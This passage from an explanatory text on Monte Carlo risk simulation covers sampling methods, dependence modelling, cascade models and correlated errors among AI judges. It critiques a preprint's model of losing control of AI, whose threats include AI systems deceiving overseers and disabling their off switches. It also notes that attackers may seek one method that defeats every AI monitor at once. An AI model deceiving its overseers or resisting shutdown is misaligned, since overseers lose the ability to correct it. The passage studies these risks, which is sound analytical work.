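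In the same example, the estimate can be badly wrong if the harm has another cause. Suppose that theft of the AI system, also with a probability of 1 in 10,000, would cause the harm by itself. The true probability of harm is then about 2 in 10,000. If the analyst leaves the probability of theft unaltered, 97% of simulations with 300 runs will contain no theft. Their estimates will be about 1 in 10,000, half the true figure, with an apparent error of only 10%. In the remaining 3%, a single run with a theft but neither of the two failures has a weight of 3.9, which is enough to raise the estimate above 1%.

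More extreme changes to the probabilities make the weights more uneven. If the analyst had raised the two failure probabilities to 99%, a run with a theft and neither failure would have had a weight of 9,801. Sandia Labs warns in a tutorial about "weight degeneracy", in which a few runs carry nearly all the weight. In the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) notes that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also produce an infinite variance, which makes the usual standard error meaningless.

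*Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) offers a partial remedy, which is to mix the original probabilities into the altered ones. If a tenth of the draws come from the original network, no weight can exceed ten. This limits the weights but does not make theft more common in the simulation. The analyst still has to know about that route and raise its probability too, so it helps to list the minimal cut sets first. For larger networks, *AIS-BN* (2011) describes an adaptive version, in which the computer adjusts the altered tables using the results of earlier runs and still draws causes before effects.

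Splitting methods copy the runs that come closest to the rare event, without changing the model's probabilities. The analyst divides the route to harm into stages. When a run reaches a stage, the computer makes several copies of it and continues each with new random numbers. The estimated probability of harm is the product of the shares of runs that pass each stage. If a tenth of runs pass each of four stages, the estimate is 1 in 10,000. Under ideal conditions, 3,600 runs at each stage, or 14,400 in all, give this estimate a relative error of 10%.

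Splitting works best in models that unfold over time, where a run can come gradually closer to harm. It fails if the stages are a poor guide to what happens later. For example, copying the runs with the most visible small incidents will miss a catastrophe that usually begins quietly. Copies also share a history, so if only three runs pass the first stage and all three have intense competition, every later run will have it too. The effective number of independent runs will then be much smaller than the total.

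### Spreading the draws evenly

Latin hypercube sampling spreads draws more evenly across a range than ordinary random sampling, which leaves gaps and clusters, especially when there are few draws. To take ten draws of b between 0.5 and 0.9, the analyst divides the range into ten slices of equal probability and draws one value from each. She does the same for every other uncertain input, then combines the values of the different inputs at random. If b is the only uncertain input, the average P(H) has a standard error of 0.32 points with ten ordinary draws and 0.03 points with ten Latin hypercube draws. EPA generally recommends the method for complex models or when time is short, because it needs fewer runs for the same precision.

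The improvement is large here because P(H) is linear in b. Latin hypercube sampling spreads each input evenly but doesn't ensure that unusual combinations occur. Suppose a harm requires two independent inputs to both be in the top 1% of their ranges. A sample of 100 Latin hypercube draws always includes one such value for each input, but there is only a 1% chance that the two fall in the same run, about the same as with 100 ordinary draws. The usual formula for the standard error also doesn't apply, so the analyst has to repeat the whole sample several times and see how much the answers vary. Combining the slices at random also treats the inputs as independent, which may be wrong.

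### Reporting the results

A simulation that records losses produces a distribution, and different summaries of it can give very different impressions. Suppose each run of the example network represents one year, and severe harm costs $1 billion in 70% of cases, $10 billion in 25% and $100 billion in 5%. These figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Summary of the annual loss | Value |
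|---|---|
| Median | $0 |
| Mean | $0.64 billion |
| Probability of losing at least $1 billion | 7.8% |
| Probability of losing at least $10 billion | 2.3% |
| Probability of losing at least $100 billion | 0.39% |
| 95% value at risk | $1 billion |
| 95% expected shortfall | $12.2 billion |
| 99% value at risk | $10 billion |
| 99% expected shortfall | $45.1 billion |

The median is zero because most years have no severe harm. The three probabilities are points on an exceedance curve, which is another name for Kaplan and Garrick's damage curve. A two-layer simulation gives one curve for each pass through the outer loop. With b between 0.5 and 0.9, for instance, the probability of losing at least $10 billion ranges from 1.8% to 2.9%.

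The 95% value at risk is the 95th percentile of annual losses, the smallest amount that losses stay at or below in at least 95% of years. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst years, here the worst 5% or 1%. Value at risk is easier to explain but doesn't measure the size of losses beyond it. If the worst harm cost $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, both values at risk in the table would stay the same, while the 95% expected shortfall would rise to $82 billion. A 90% value at risk would be zero in either case.

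A drawback of expected shortfall is that it depends on a small number of runs. In 10,000 runs, about 39 have a loss of $100 billion. That number typically varies by six through chance, which changes the 95% expected shortfall by more than $1 billion. For this reason, *Further Variance Reduction Methods*, a set of course notes on financial simulation, presents both measures as natural uses for importance sampling.

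Neither measure can recover extreme outcomes that are missing from the inputs. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the ranges in their method describe uncertainty about average values, so the method probably understates total risk when rare, extreme outcomes account for much of the harm. They recommend modelling these outcomes separately.

The mean and the median can also be far apart for an uncertain probability or an expected loss. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) found this in their model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. When the model used estimates from human experts, more than three quarters of the sampled values were below the mean. They note that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given level of harm to an expected value.

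*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry in an essay contest on AI forecasts, is mainly about which average to report. Bates calculated a best estimate of about 1.6% for the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and argued that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. The 1.6% is a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n values, which gives high values less influence than an ordinary mean does. Bates preferred to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

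That statement can be true while the overall probability of catastrophe is well above 3%. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The median and the geometric mean are both 1%. But in 3,000 runs, a thousand at each value, the expected number of catastrophes is 1 + 10 + 100 = 111, or 3.7% of runs. The overall probability of catastrophe is therefore the ordinary mean, which Bates's 1.6% understates. The median indicates where the unknown risk probably lies.

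The ordinary mean depends heavily on the least certain part of the range. In this case, nine tenths of it comes from the possibility that the risk is 10%, and EPA notes that analysts typically know least about the extremes of their inputs. It recommends plotting the full distribution with the mean marked and discussing the quality of the evidence for the extremes.

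## When inputs depend on each other

Monte Carlo software normally draws each input independently unless the analyst links them. Cooke and Waij (1986), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Generalized Knowledge Dependence with Application to Human Reliability*, argued that this assumption of independence often fails in real risk calculations. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, lists ignoring correlations as a typical pitfall of the method.

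Inputs can depend on each other in several ways, and each needs a different correction. Failures may have a common cause, as the flaw and the failed response do in the example network. The same unknown value may appear in several parts of the model. Losses that look unrelated in ordinary years may all become large in a bad year.

### Failures with a common cause

If the analyst knows the common cause, the best correction is to add it to the network, as the example network does with competition. But nobody can list every cause that two safeguards might share. Two filters for dangerous requests could fail together because one engineer configured both, their developers used the same training data, or they run in the same data centre. The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, uses the term "common cause failure" for potentially significant dependencies that the fault trees and event trees leave out.

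The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for them. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables the whole group, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each of two safeguards fails with probability q, then

P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q and β both at 10%, the two safeguards fail together about 1.8% of the time, against 1% if they were independent.

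The term βq also limits what redundancy can achieve. Ten independent components that each fail 1% of the time have a 10⁻²⁰ probability of all failing together. If 1% of the failures have a common cause, that probability rises to about 1 in 10,000, and adding an eleventh component would hardly change it.

The model is crude because it assumes a common cause always disables the whole group, never just two components out of three. A handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also covers more detailed versions, such as the alpha-factor model, which has separate fractions for failures that disable two components, three components and so on. Engineers estimate these fractions from failure records, or score a system's design and maintenance against a checklist. AI safeguards have few such records. They may also belong to several overlapping groups, for example if a filter shares its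 training data with one system and its cloud provider with another. For now, any value of β for AI safeguards is largely a judgement.

### One unknown value in several places

Suppose two safeguards contain the same type of filter. Nobody knows how often it fails, but 10% and 50% seem equally likely, which averages 30%. A simulation that draws a separate rate for each safeguard has both failing in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of runs. This is a mistake, because if the rate is 50% for one safeguard, it is 50% for the other too. With one shared draw,

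P(both fail) = 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.13

Kaplan and another risk analyst, George Apostolakis, described this error in 1981. The difference of four percentage points equals the variance of the unknown rate, so the error grows as the rate becomes more uncertain. The relative error also grows with the number of safeguards. With three safeguards, all three would fail in 2.7% of runs with separate draws and 6.3% with a shared draw.

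A shared draw can also lower the risk, as it did with the ten-year probability of an accident in the earlier example. The probability that at least one of the two safeguards fails is 47% with a shared draw and 51% without one.

This dependence comes from parameter uncertainty. For any given rate, the safeguards fail independently, but a failure in one makes the higher rate more likely, which raises the probability that the other fails from 30% to 43%. Enough testing would establish the rate and remove this dependence, whereas dependence due to a common cause would remain even if the analyst knew every probability exactly.

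The correction is to draw each unknown quantity once per pass through the outer loop and use that value wherever the quantity appears. The choice is harder when two quantities are similar but not identical, such as the failure rates of filters from two developers. If several experts supplied the values, drawing one expert's complete set of answers at a time preserves some of the connection between them. Cooke and Waij's method instead links the uncertain failure probabilities directly and allows negative as well as positive links. A negative link would make sense if two safeguards competed for a fixed budget, so that stronger testing meant a weaker emergency team.

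### Losses that are large together

When the inputs are amounts, such as financial losses or delays, analysts often link them with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into one joint distribution with a chosen dependence. Its basis is Sklar's theorem, which for two losses is

F(x₁, x₂) = C(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂))

Here F₁(x₁) is the probability that the first loss is at most x₁, F₂(x₂) is the probability that the second is at most x₂, and F(x₁, x₂) is the probability that both are true. The copula C takes only the percentiles F₁(x₁) and F₂(x₂) as inputs, so the analyst can choose a distribution for each loss first and decide separately how the losses move together.

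A Gaussian copula takes three steps in each run:

1. Draw two numbers from bell curves, with a chosen correlation ρ between them.
2. Convert each number to its percentile on the bell curve.
3. Find the amount at that percentile in each loss's own distribution.

A t copula adds a second step, which divides both numbers by the same random quantity. In most runs this changes little, but occasionally the divisor is very small and pushes both numbers towards their extremes, as a general crisis might.

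The two copulas can look alike in ordinary years and still give very different probabilities of joint disaster. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the t copula has four degrees of freedom, the setting that controls how often the divisor is small. If the first loss is among its worst 1%, the probability that the second is also among its worst 1% is 13% with the Gaussian copula and 29% with the t copula. For the worst 0.1%, the figures are 5% and 26%. As the threshold becomes more extreme, the probability falls towards a limit called the tail dependence, which is zero for the Gaussian copula and 25% for the t copula.

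Two losses that each occur once a century would coincide once in 10,000 years if they were independent, about once in 775 years with the Gaussian copula, and about once in 350 years with the t copula. Choosing between the copulas from data would require many records of extreme losses, which do not exist for advanced AI. An analyst can still run the simulation with both and report the difference.

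### When only the separate probabilities are known

Sometimes nobody can justify any particular dependence. The Fréchet bounds then give the full range of joint probabilities that the marginal probabilities allow:

max(0, P(E) + P(F) − 1) ≤ P(E and F) ≤ min(P(E), P(F))

In the example network, the probability of a flaw is 19% and the probability of a failed response is 30%. From these two numbers alone, the probability of severe harm could be anywhere from 0 to 19%. The links in the network narrow it to 7.8%.

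The correlation φ between two yes-or-no events indicates where in the range they fall:

P(E and F) = P(E)P(F) + φ × √(P(E)(1 − P(E)) × P(F)(1 − P(F)))

A correlation of only φ = 0.12 between the flaw and the failed response raises the probability of severe harm from 5.7% to 7.8%. Dependence matters less when either failure alone would cause harm. The probability of harm then lies between 30% and 49%, whatever the dependence.

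Fréchet bounds are often too wide to settle a decision, but if even the upper bound is acceptable, the analyst does not need to estimate the dependence.

### A narrow estimate of losing control of AI

A preprint posted in June 2026, which has not been peer reviewed, applies a bow-tie diagram to the risk that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070. The diagram has six threats, including AI systems that deceive their overseers and AI systems that disable their off switches, and each threat has two or three barriers against it. The researchers multiplied the probability of each threat by the probabilities that its barriers fail to get the probability of that path, then added up the six paths. They gave every input a low, a most likely and a high value based on published estimates, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. The median probability of losing control was 12.8%, with a 90% interval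 of 11.3% to 14.4%.

That interval is narrow for a question on which experts disagree so widely. The inputs themselves have wide ranges. The failure probability of alignment techniques, for instance, ranges from 35% to 55% in the model. But the simulation draws the 23 uncertain inputs on the left side independently, so high values for some tend to cancel low values for others.

Recalculating from the ranges in the preprint's appendix shows how much depends on this choice.

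| How the inputs vary | 90% interval for losing control |
|---|---|
| Published result | 11.3% to 14.4% |
| All inputs drawn separately, recalculated | about 11.1% to 14.8% |
| One draw for each barrier that appears in several paths | about 10.7% to 15.2% |
| All inputs high or low together | 6.4% to 23.5% |

The third row matters because some barriers recur across threats. Alignment techniques guard against three of the six threats, and so do limits on computing power. If alignment techniques work badly against one of their three threats, they will probably work badly against the other two. Using one value for each recurring barrier widens the interval only a little, because most of the inputs remain independent.

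Letting all the inputs move together makes the interval more than five times as wide as the published one, although the average rises only from 12.9% to about 13.6%. Complete dependence and complete independence are both extreme assumptions. A handful of reports and surveys supplied most of the inputs, so an error in one source could shift many inputs in the same direction. In the preprint's own sensitivity analysis, moving just the six threat probabilities together to their low or high ends produced results from 8.2% to 17.9%, far outside the 90% interval. The preprint presents the narrow interval as a sign of robustness under its assumptions, but it is closer to what PBL calls "hyper precision", in which educated guesses produce results with more digits than the guesses can support.

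Even if the barriers' failure rates were known, the barriers might fail together. The first path has three barriers with most likely failure probabilities of 60%, 40% and 45%. Multiplying them gives 10.8%, but the Fréchet bounds allow anything from 0 to 40%. Applying the bounds to all six paths and adding the results, as the preprint does with its own path estimates, gives a total between 0 and 37.7%. The upper end requires each path's barriers to fail together as often as possible, which is unlikely. But an AI system able to deceive its overseers might well defeat several barriers at once, and the researchers acknowledge that their model may underestimate correlated failures.

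The preprint's severity figure has a different fault. The preprint gives an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10 if people lose control, and concludes that barriers on the right side would catch about 75% of the potential harm. The appendix does not support this reading. Multiplying each consequence's severity by the failure probabilities of its barriers and adding the six results gives 14.1, which is above the top of the scale because the model adds up consequences that can occur together. Multiplying 14.1 by the 12.8% probability of losing control gives 1.8, close to the published figure. The 1.85 therefore seems to include the probability that people lose control, so it is not the expected severity once they have lost it.

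### Borrowed distributions and a simulated supply chain

The numbers in the bow-tie model came from expert opinion because there are no records of people losing control of advanced AI. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes filling such gaps with "lookalike" distributions from similar processes. For an AI-driven robot that picks goods in a warehouse, the analyst could start with the recorded times of older robots and add a small probability of a very long delay. The analyst could also start with the distribution of the system that AI will replace and refit it as new data arrive.

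This gives the analyst a reasonable starting point for estimating everyday performance. It helps less with disasters, because records of older robots do not include the failures specific to AI. The analyst still has to guess the size and probability of the added delays, which largely determine the worst outcomes.

Perrier demonstrates the approach on an invented supply chain with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods and delivering them. One version joins the stages with a Gaussian copula. The other uses a Markov chain, a model that moves between states such as normal operation, minor failure and major failure with a set probability for each move. "Some AI" means AI takes over only the picking.

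| 95% measure of total cost or delay | No AI | Some AI | Full AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula: value at risk | 42.8 | 37.8 | 30.6 |
| Copula: expected shortfall | 50.5 | 44.8 | 63.1 |
| Markov chain: value at risk | 91.4 | 127.6 | 166.6 |
| Markov chain: expected shortfall | 129.8 | 165.6 | 210.8 |

With more AI, value at risk (the level that losses exceed in 5% of runs) falls in the copula version and rises in the Markov version. This difference can't be attributed to the choice of dependence alone, because the two versions differ in many other ways. Without AI, the average total is 13 in the copula version and 40 in the Markov version. The Markov version also assumes that AI opens a new route to major failure, which partly builds in larger losses. Perrier interprets the results as showing how correlated AI failures can amplify risk. Isolating that effect would require keeping each stage's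 distribution fixed and changing only the dependence.

The fall in the copula version probably has little to do with dependence either. Without AI, the average total is 12.97, close to the sum of the average forecasting error (0), picking time (10) and delivery time (3.1). This suggests that the model simply adds a percentage error to two lengths of time. If so, the forecasting error accounts for most of the spread, because its variance is 225, compared with 20 for picking and less than 3 for delivery. Perrier assumes that AI cuts the standard deviation of this error from 15 to 10, which would by itself lower value at risk considerably.

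The "extreme" forecasting errors that Perrier adds to the full-AI version are also mislabelled. They average 3.7, while ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10 and an average size of about 8. Only about 5% of the "extreme" errors exceed 10, compared with 32% of the ordinary ones. The jump in expected shortfall to 63.1 must therefore come from another part of the model.

### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

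Developers often use one AI model to check another, or let several models vote. In a risk network these checks appear as separate safeguards, and the analyst has to decide how independent they are. Researchers have begun to measure their independence, mostly by comparing the models' mistakes on test questions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. In the smaller group, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice. In the larger group, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

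Results for recent leading models are similar. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each agreed with the reference answer 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. With that correlation, two checks that each miss 8% of problems would both miss 4.8% of them, compared with 0.64% if the checks were independent.

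Larger panels have the same weakness. A common measure of how much independent information n models provide is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on relations between sentences, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent models. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if they were independent. As in the beta-factor model, adding more safeguards of the same kind soon stops helping.

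Voting can even be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Correlated errors also affect any simulation whose inputs come from AI models instead of human experts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas the typical figure among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models when they estimate unknown quantities. Thirty such estimates carry about as much information as 1.65 independent ones, so an analyst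 who treated them as thirty independent opinions would get a misleadingly narrow range.

The size of the correlation is much less certain than its direction, partly because it depends on how answers are graded. If an answer key is wrong, accurate models will all seem to make the same mistake. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested systems from six AI companies on 41 questions and found an average correlation of 0.43 under one way of grading and 0.21 under another. The correlation also varies between models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another.

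Choosing models carefully may therefore reduce shared failures. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how differently they wrote, using a measure based on how well a computer could compress their responses together. After correction for chance, shared wrong answers were about half as common among the most different pairs as among the most similar. The relationship was fairly weak, and they did not test whether choosing different models would make a combined system more reliable. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Mixing the two groups raised the effective number of models, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

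An average correlation can also hide the most important failures. In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues changed some of the reference answers so that a group of judges with the same bias would be wrong together. The majority's decisions became less reliable, yet the average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. Someone who looked only at the average would have thought the judges had become more independent of each other.

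These tests measure mistakes on questions, not how often AI monitors miss the same attack, and a capable attacker would look for a method that defeats all the monitors at once. The results are a good reason to link AI-based safeguards in a risk network, but the strength of the link should be a range. For example, if two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, they would both miss 1% if they were independent, 2.9% at a correlation of 0.21, and 4.9% at 0.43.

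## Cascades and feedback over time

In the example network, competition makes developers cut tests short, and short tests let a flaw through, but the flaw has no effect on competition. In practice it probably would have one. Rivals might rush out products to win over the troubled developer's customers, or the whole industry might slow down. Modeling that response requires a link from the flaw back to competition. This link would create a loop, which a Bayesian network cannot contain.

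### Why feedback needs time steps

A computer simulates a Bayesian network by sampling causes before their effects. In a loop, each event depends on another, so no event can be sampled first. The probabilities also fail to add up to 1. Suppose two events each have a probability of 90% if the other occurs and 10% if it does not. Multiplying one probability for each event gives 0.81 for both events, 0.81 for neither, and 0.01 for each of the two cases in which only one occurs. The total is 1.64, so these products cannot be the probabilities of the four outcomes.

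The usual solution is a dynamic Bayesian network, which has a copy of the network for each time step and carries feedback into the next copy. For example, competition in year 1 affects testing in year 1, and a flaw in year 1 affects competition in year 2. The links no longer form a loop, so the computer can sample each year's events in order.

Suppose that competition in the example network carries over from one year to the next unless a flaw reaches deployment. In an "escalation" version, a flaw always makes competition intense the following year. In a "restraint" version, a flaw always ends intense competition. A flaw has a probability of 29.5% in a year of intense competition and 8.5% in any other year, so

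Escalation: P(A next year) = P(A) + (1 − P(A)) × 0.085

Restraint: P(A next year) = P(A) × (1 − 0.295)

| Year | Intense competition (escalation) | Severe harm (escalation) | Intense competition (restraint) | Severe harm (restraint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7.8% | 50% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 54% | 8.4% | 35% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 58% | 8.9% | 25% | 4.3% |

By the third year, severe harm is about twice as likely under escalation as under restraint. If the same rules held indefinitely, its yearly probability would rise towards 14.75% under escalation and fall towards 0.85% under restraint. The difference is smaller over the first three years combined, when the probability of at least one severe harm is 21.8% under escalation and 17.7% under restraint.

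The direction of the feedback therefore matters more the further ahead the analyst looks, but there is little evidence about it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that economic incentives may lead companies to deploy AI in high-stakes areas without sufficient safeguards. That supports the link from competition to shortened testing, but it is not evidence for any particular response to an incident. Giving both versions equal weight would produce 6.6% for the third year, which is wrong whichever version is true, so it is better to report the two results separately.

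Copying the network for each year adds little work, because the same tables apply every year. The only new table gives the probability of intense competition for each combination of last year's competition and last year's flaw, which takes four numbers. Choosing the length of the time step is harder. If developers respond to an incident within weeks, a yearly model makes the feedback too slow. The model above assumes that only the previous year matters, so if an incident kept developers cautious for three years, the network would need links that skip years.

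### Two rules for a cascade

When failures spread between many similar things, such as computer systems, banks or AI agents, analysts often replace the separate tables with one rule that applies everywhere. For example, five computer systems might have two-way links between 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5. System 1 has failed, and its neighbours are systems 2 and 3.

Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, studied how a new product spreads by word of mouth. One of their two main models, the independent cascade, works just as well for failures:

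1. Each newly failed system gets one chance to trigger each neighbour that still works, with a set probability for each link.
2. The neighbours that fail become the newly failed systems in the next step.
3. The cascade ends when a step produces no new failures.

Suppose each link has a 50% chance of passing on a failure. In one run, system 1 triggers system 2 (the draw is 0.34) but not system 3 (0.81), and makes no further attempts. System 2 then triggers system 4 (0.12). System 4 does not trigger system 3 (0.67) but does trigger system 5 (0.45), which has no working neighbours left. The cascade ends with four failures, and system 3 is still working after two attempts. Over many runs, the average is 2.78 failures, including the first.

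Under the threshold rule, which the sociologist Duncan Watts introduced in 2002, each system has a fixed threshold and fails once the share of its neighbours that have failed exceeds it. *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (2010) restates this rule, with all systems updating at the same time and none recovering.

If every threshold in the five-system network is 0.45, systems 2 and 3 fail in the first step because half of each one's neighbours have already failed. System 4 fails in the second step because two of its three neighbours have then failed, and system 5 fails in the third. If every threshold is 0.55 instead, systems 2 and 3 survive and the cascade never starts, so raising all the thresholds by 0.1 reduces the number of failures from five to one. Raising only system 4's threshold from 0.45 to 0.7 would stop the cascade after three failures and protect system 5.

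The independent cascade uses a new random draw for every attempt to spread, whereas a threshold model can draw all its thresholds at the start and is deterministic after that. Kempe and colleagues draw the thresholds at random because nobody knows their true values, which makes the thresholds a source of parameter uncertainty. An analyst who wants to keep parameter uncertainty separate from chance should draw them in the outer loop.

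The choice of rule can reverse the effect of adding links. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, compares the conditions for a large outbreak in simple random networks where each node has k links on average. A disease can spread widely if its transmission rate relative to recovery is above 1/k. Under the threshold rule, a large cascade is possible if the threshold is below 1/k. Both limits fall from 25% with four links per node to 10% with ten, so the disease spreads more easily but the threshold cascade is harder to start, because one failed neighbour is a smaller share of ten than of four.

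The right rule for an AI system depends on how it uses its inputs. A program that acts on any single warning resembles the independent cascade. A program that acts only when most of its sources agree is closer to the threshold rule, and additional healthy sources protect it.

### Why large networks need simulation

Kempe and colleagues show that in an independent cascade, the computer can make every random draw before the cascade begins. Each link is then either live or blocked, and a system fails if a path of live links connects it to the starting failure. This allows an exact calculation for small networks by listing every pattern of live and blocked links, finding the failures in each, and weighting them by the pattern's probability.

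Five links have 32 patterns, and each additional link doubles the number, so a network with 515 links, such as the model of global risks below, has about 10¹⁵⁵. Some methods avoid listing every pattern in some networks, but no efficient exact method is known for large networks in general. Kempe and colleagues therefore estimate the average size of a cascade by simulating it repeatedly. The number of runs needed depends on how much the size varies from run to run, not on the number of patterns.

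### The tipping point

Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure triggers directly. The first failure triggers R others on average, those trigger R² between them, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

| R | Expected total failures |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

At R = 1, the sum grows without limit. Above 1, a cascade can grow until it runs out of new targets, although some still die out early. If the number of new failures that each failure triggers follows a Poisson distribution, as is usual when there are many independent chances of a failure and each is small, 42% of cascades die out at R = 1.5.

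Near the tipping point, a small error in the strength of the links can greatly change the result. Suppose each system could bring down ten neighbours. If the probability for each link is 9%, R is 0.9 and the expected total is 10 failures. At 9.5% the expected total is 20, and at 10% the formula gives no finite total. Few experts could say whether such a probability is 9% or 9.5%.

Using the average input also no longer gives the average output, although it did for severe harm in the example network. If R is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.98, the expected total is equally likely to be 5 or 50, which averages 27.5. Using the average R of 0.89 instead gives a total of only about 9. An analyst therefore has to run the calculation over the whole range of R.

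Past records may not show how close a system is to the tipping point. With the Poisson pattern, 41% of cascades end with the first failure when R = 0.9, and 39% do when R = 0.95, so a short record would look much the same in both cases. The analyst would have to observe the direct consequences of about 1,400 failures to separate those two values of R by two standard errors.

The formula assumes that every failure reaches new nodes. In a real network, several failures may reach the same neighbour, and the total cannot exceed the number of nodes, so the formula tends to overstate large cascades. Large networks still show the sudden change near the tipping point. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that small changes in individual AI systems can suddenly change the behaviour of a whole network, even when each system works as intended in isolation. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*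 (2024) describes how minor disturbances could spread until they cross a threshold, and cites the World Economic Forum's map of global risks as an attempt to chart the connections.

### A model of global risks

The World Economic Forum surveys experts every year about major global risks and the connections between them. Szymanski, Lin and colleagues turned the 2013 survey into a simulation in *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, first posted in 2013 and published in 2015. The survey drew on more than 1,000 experts and gave each of 50 risks, from water shortages to cyberattacks, an average likelihood over ten years on a scale of 1 to 5.

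The experts also named pairs of risks that influence each other. Szymanski and colleagues added a two-way link for each pair that at least one expert had named, which produced 515 links, 42% of all possible pairs. To fit the model to events, they searched news reports, academic articles and Wikipedia and marked each risk as active or inactive in each of the 156 months from 2000 to 2012.

The model moves forward one month at a time. An inactive risk can start by itself, or any neighbour that was active in the previous month can trigger it. The noisy-OR rule combines these probabilities, with the risk's own probability of starting as the leak. An active risk continues into the next month with a probability that doesn't depend on its neighbours, and it can start again after it ends. Each month, an active risk gets a new chance to trigger its neighbours, whereas a failure in the independent cascade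 gets only one.

Thirteen years of history provided too little data to estimate separate probabilities for 50 risks and 515 links, so Szymanski and colleagues fitted just three numbers. These convert the experts' ratings into the rates at which risks start on their own, spread and continue. For a risk rated 50% likely over ten years, the fitted values imply a 22% probability of starting on its own in that time. If five neighbouring risks are active throughout the decade, the probability that it starts rises to 52%. Once active, such a risk lasts about a year on average.

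The model fitted the history better with links than without them. Its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the observed history, was −415.6 with links and −420.1 without. The links therefore make the history about 90 times as probable and require one extra fitted number, an improvement that is statistically significant at the 1% level. Dropping the experts' ratings and giving every risk the same rates worsened the fit much more than removing the links did, to −437.1. Most of the model's fit to the history thus comes from differences in how common the risks are, and a smaller part comes from the links.

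The improvement doesn't prove that one risk triggers another, because the model leaves out common causes. If the 2008 financial crisis set off several economic risks at about the same time, the model would count some of that coincidence as spread.

In a million simulations of the model with links between risks, about 13.8 risks were active at a time on average, and the number was between 8 and 19 about 80% of the time. The model without links gave an average of 10.75. The links add more than this difference of about three risks, because the model without links was fitted separately and compensates with a higher rate of risks starting by themselves. Removing the links from the first model while keeping its other rates would leave fewer than 10.75 risks active on average.

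Severe income disparity was the risk most likely to start on its own and most likely to trigger others, and it was active 90% of the time. Cyberattacks were common but triggered little else. Respondents to the forum's 2026 survey also named inequality the most interconnected risk, according to Risk & Insurance's *Global Leaders Brace for Turbulent Decade as Competition Eclipses Cooperation*. This only weakly confirms the model, because the model's links between risks came from an earlier edition of the same survey.

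Szymanski and colleagues also simulated cascades from a single risk, with no other risk allowed to start by itself. A cascade that began with a water supply crisis had a more than 1% chance of lasting over 10,000 months, or over 800 years. This result depends on rates estimated from 13 years of data staying constant throughout. It mainly suggests that the fitted network is above its tipping point, so active risks keep restarting one another.

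### Later versions of the global model

The share of a cascade that comes from spread is hard to estimate from historical records. In *Limits of Risk Predictability in a Cascading Alternating Renewal Process Model*, Lin, Moussawi and colleagues (2017) simulated fires in invented cities, where houses could catch fire on their own or from a neighbour, and then tried to recover the known rates from the simulated records. Their estimates of how often fires started on their own and how often they spread had the largest errors, because the records did not include the cause of each fire and a higher value for one rate could make up for a lower value for the other.

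The errors shrank with roughly the square root of the length of the record, just as sampling error does with the number of runs. The test conditions were favourable because the same model generated and analysed the data. Real events may follow different rules, which would add errors that the test could not detect.

In *Evolution of threats in the global risk network*, Niu, Moussawi and colleagues (2018) refitted the global model to each of the forum's surveys from 2013 to 2017 and extended the record of events to the end of 2016. They found in tests that the starting and spreading rates could be off by up to 20%. Their worst simulations of the following 12 months were also off by about 20%. The same error could matter much more near a tipping point. In the simple branching model, it could turn an R of 0.8 into 0.96 and raise the expected total from 5 to 25.

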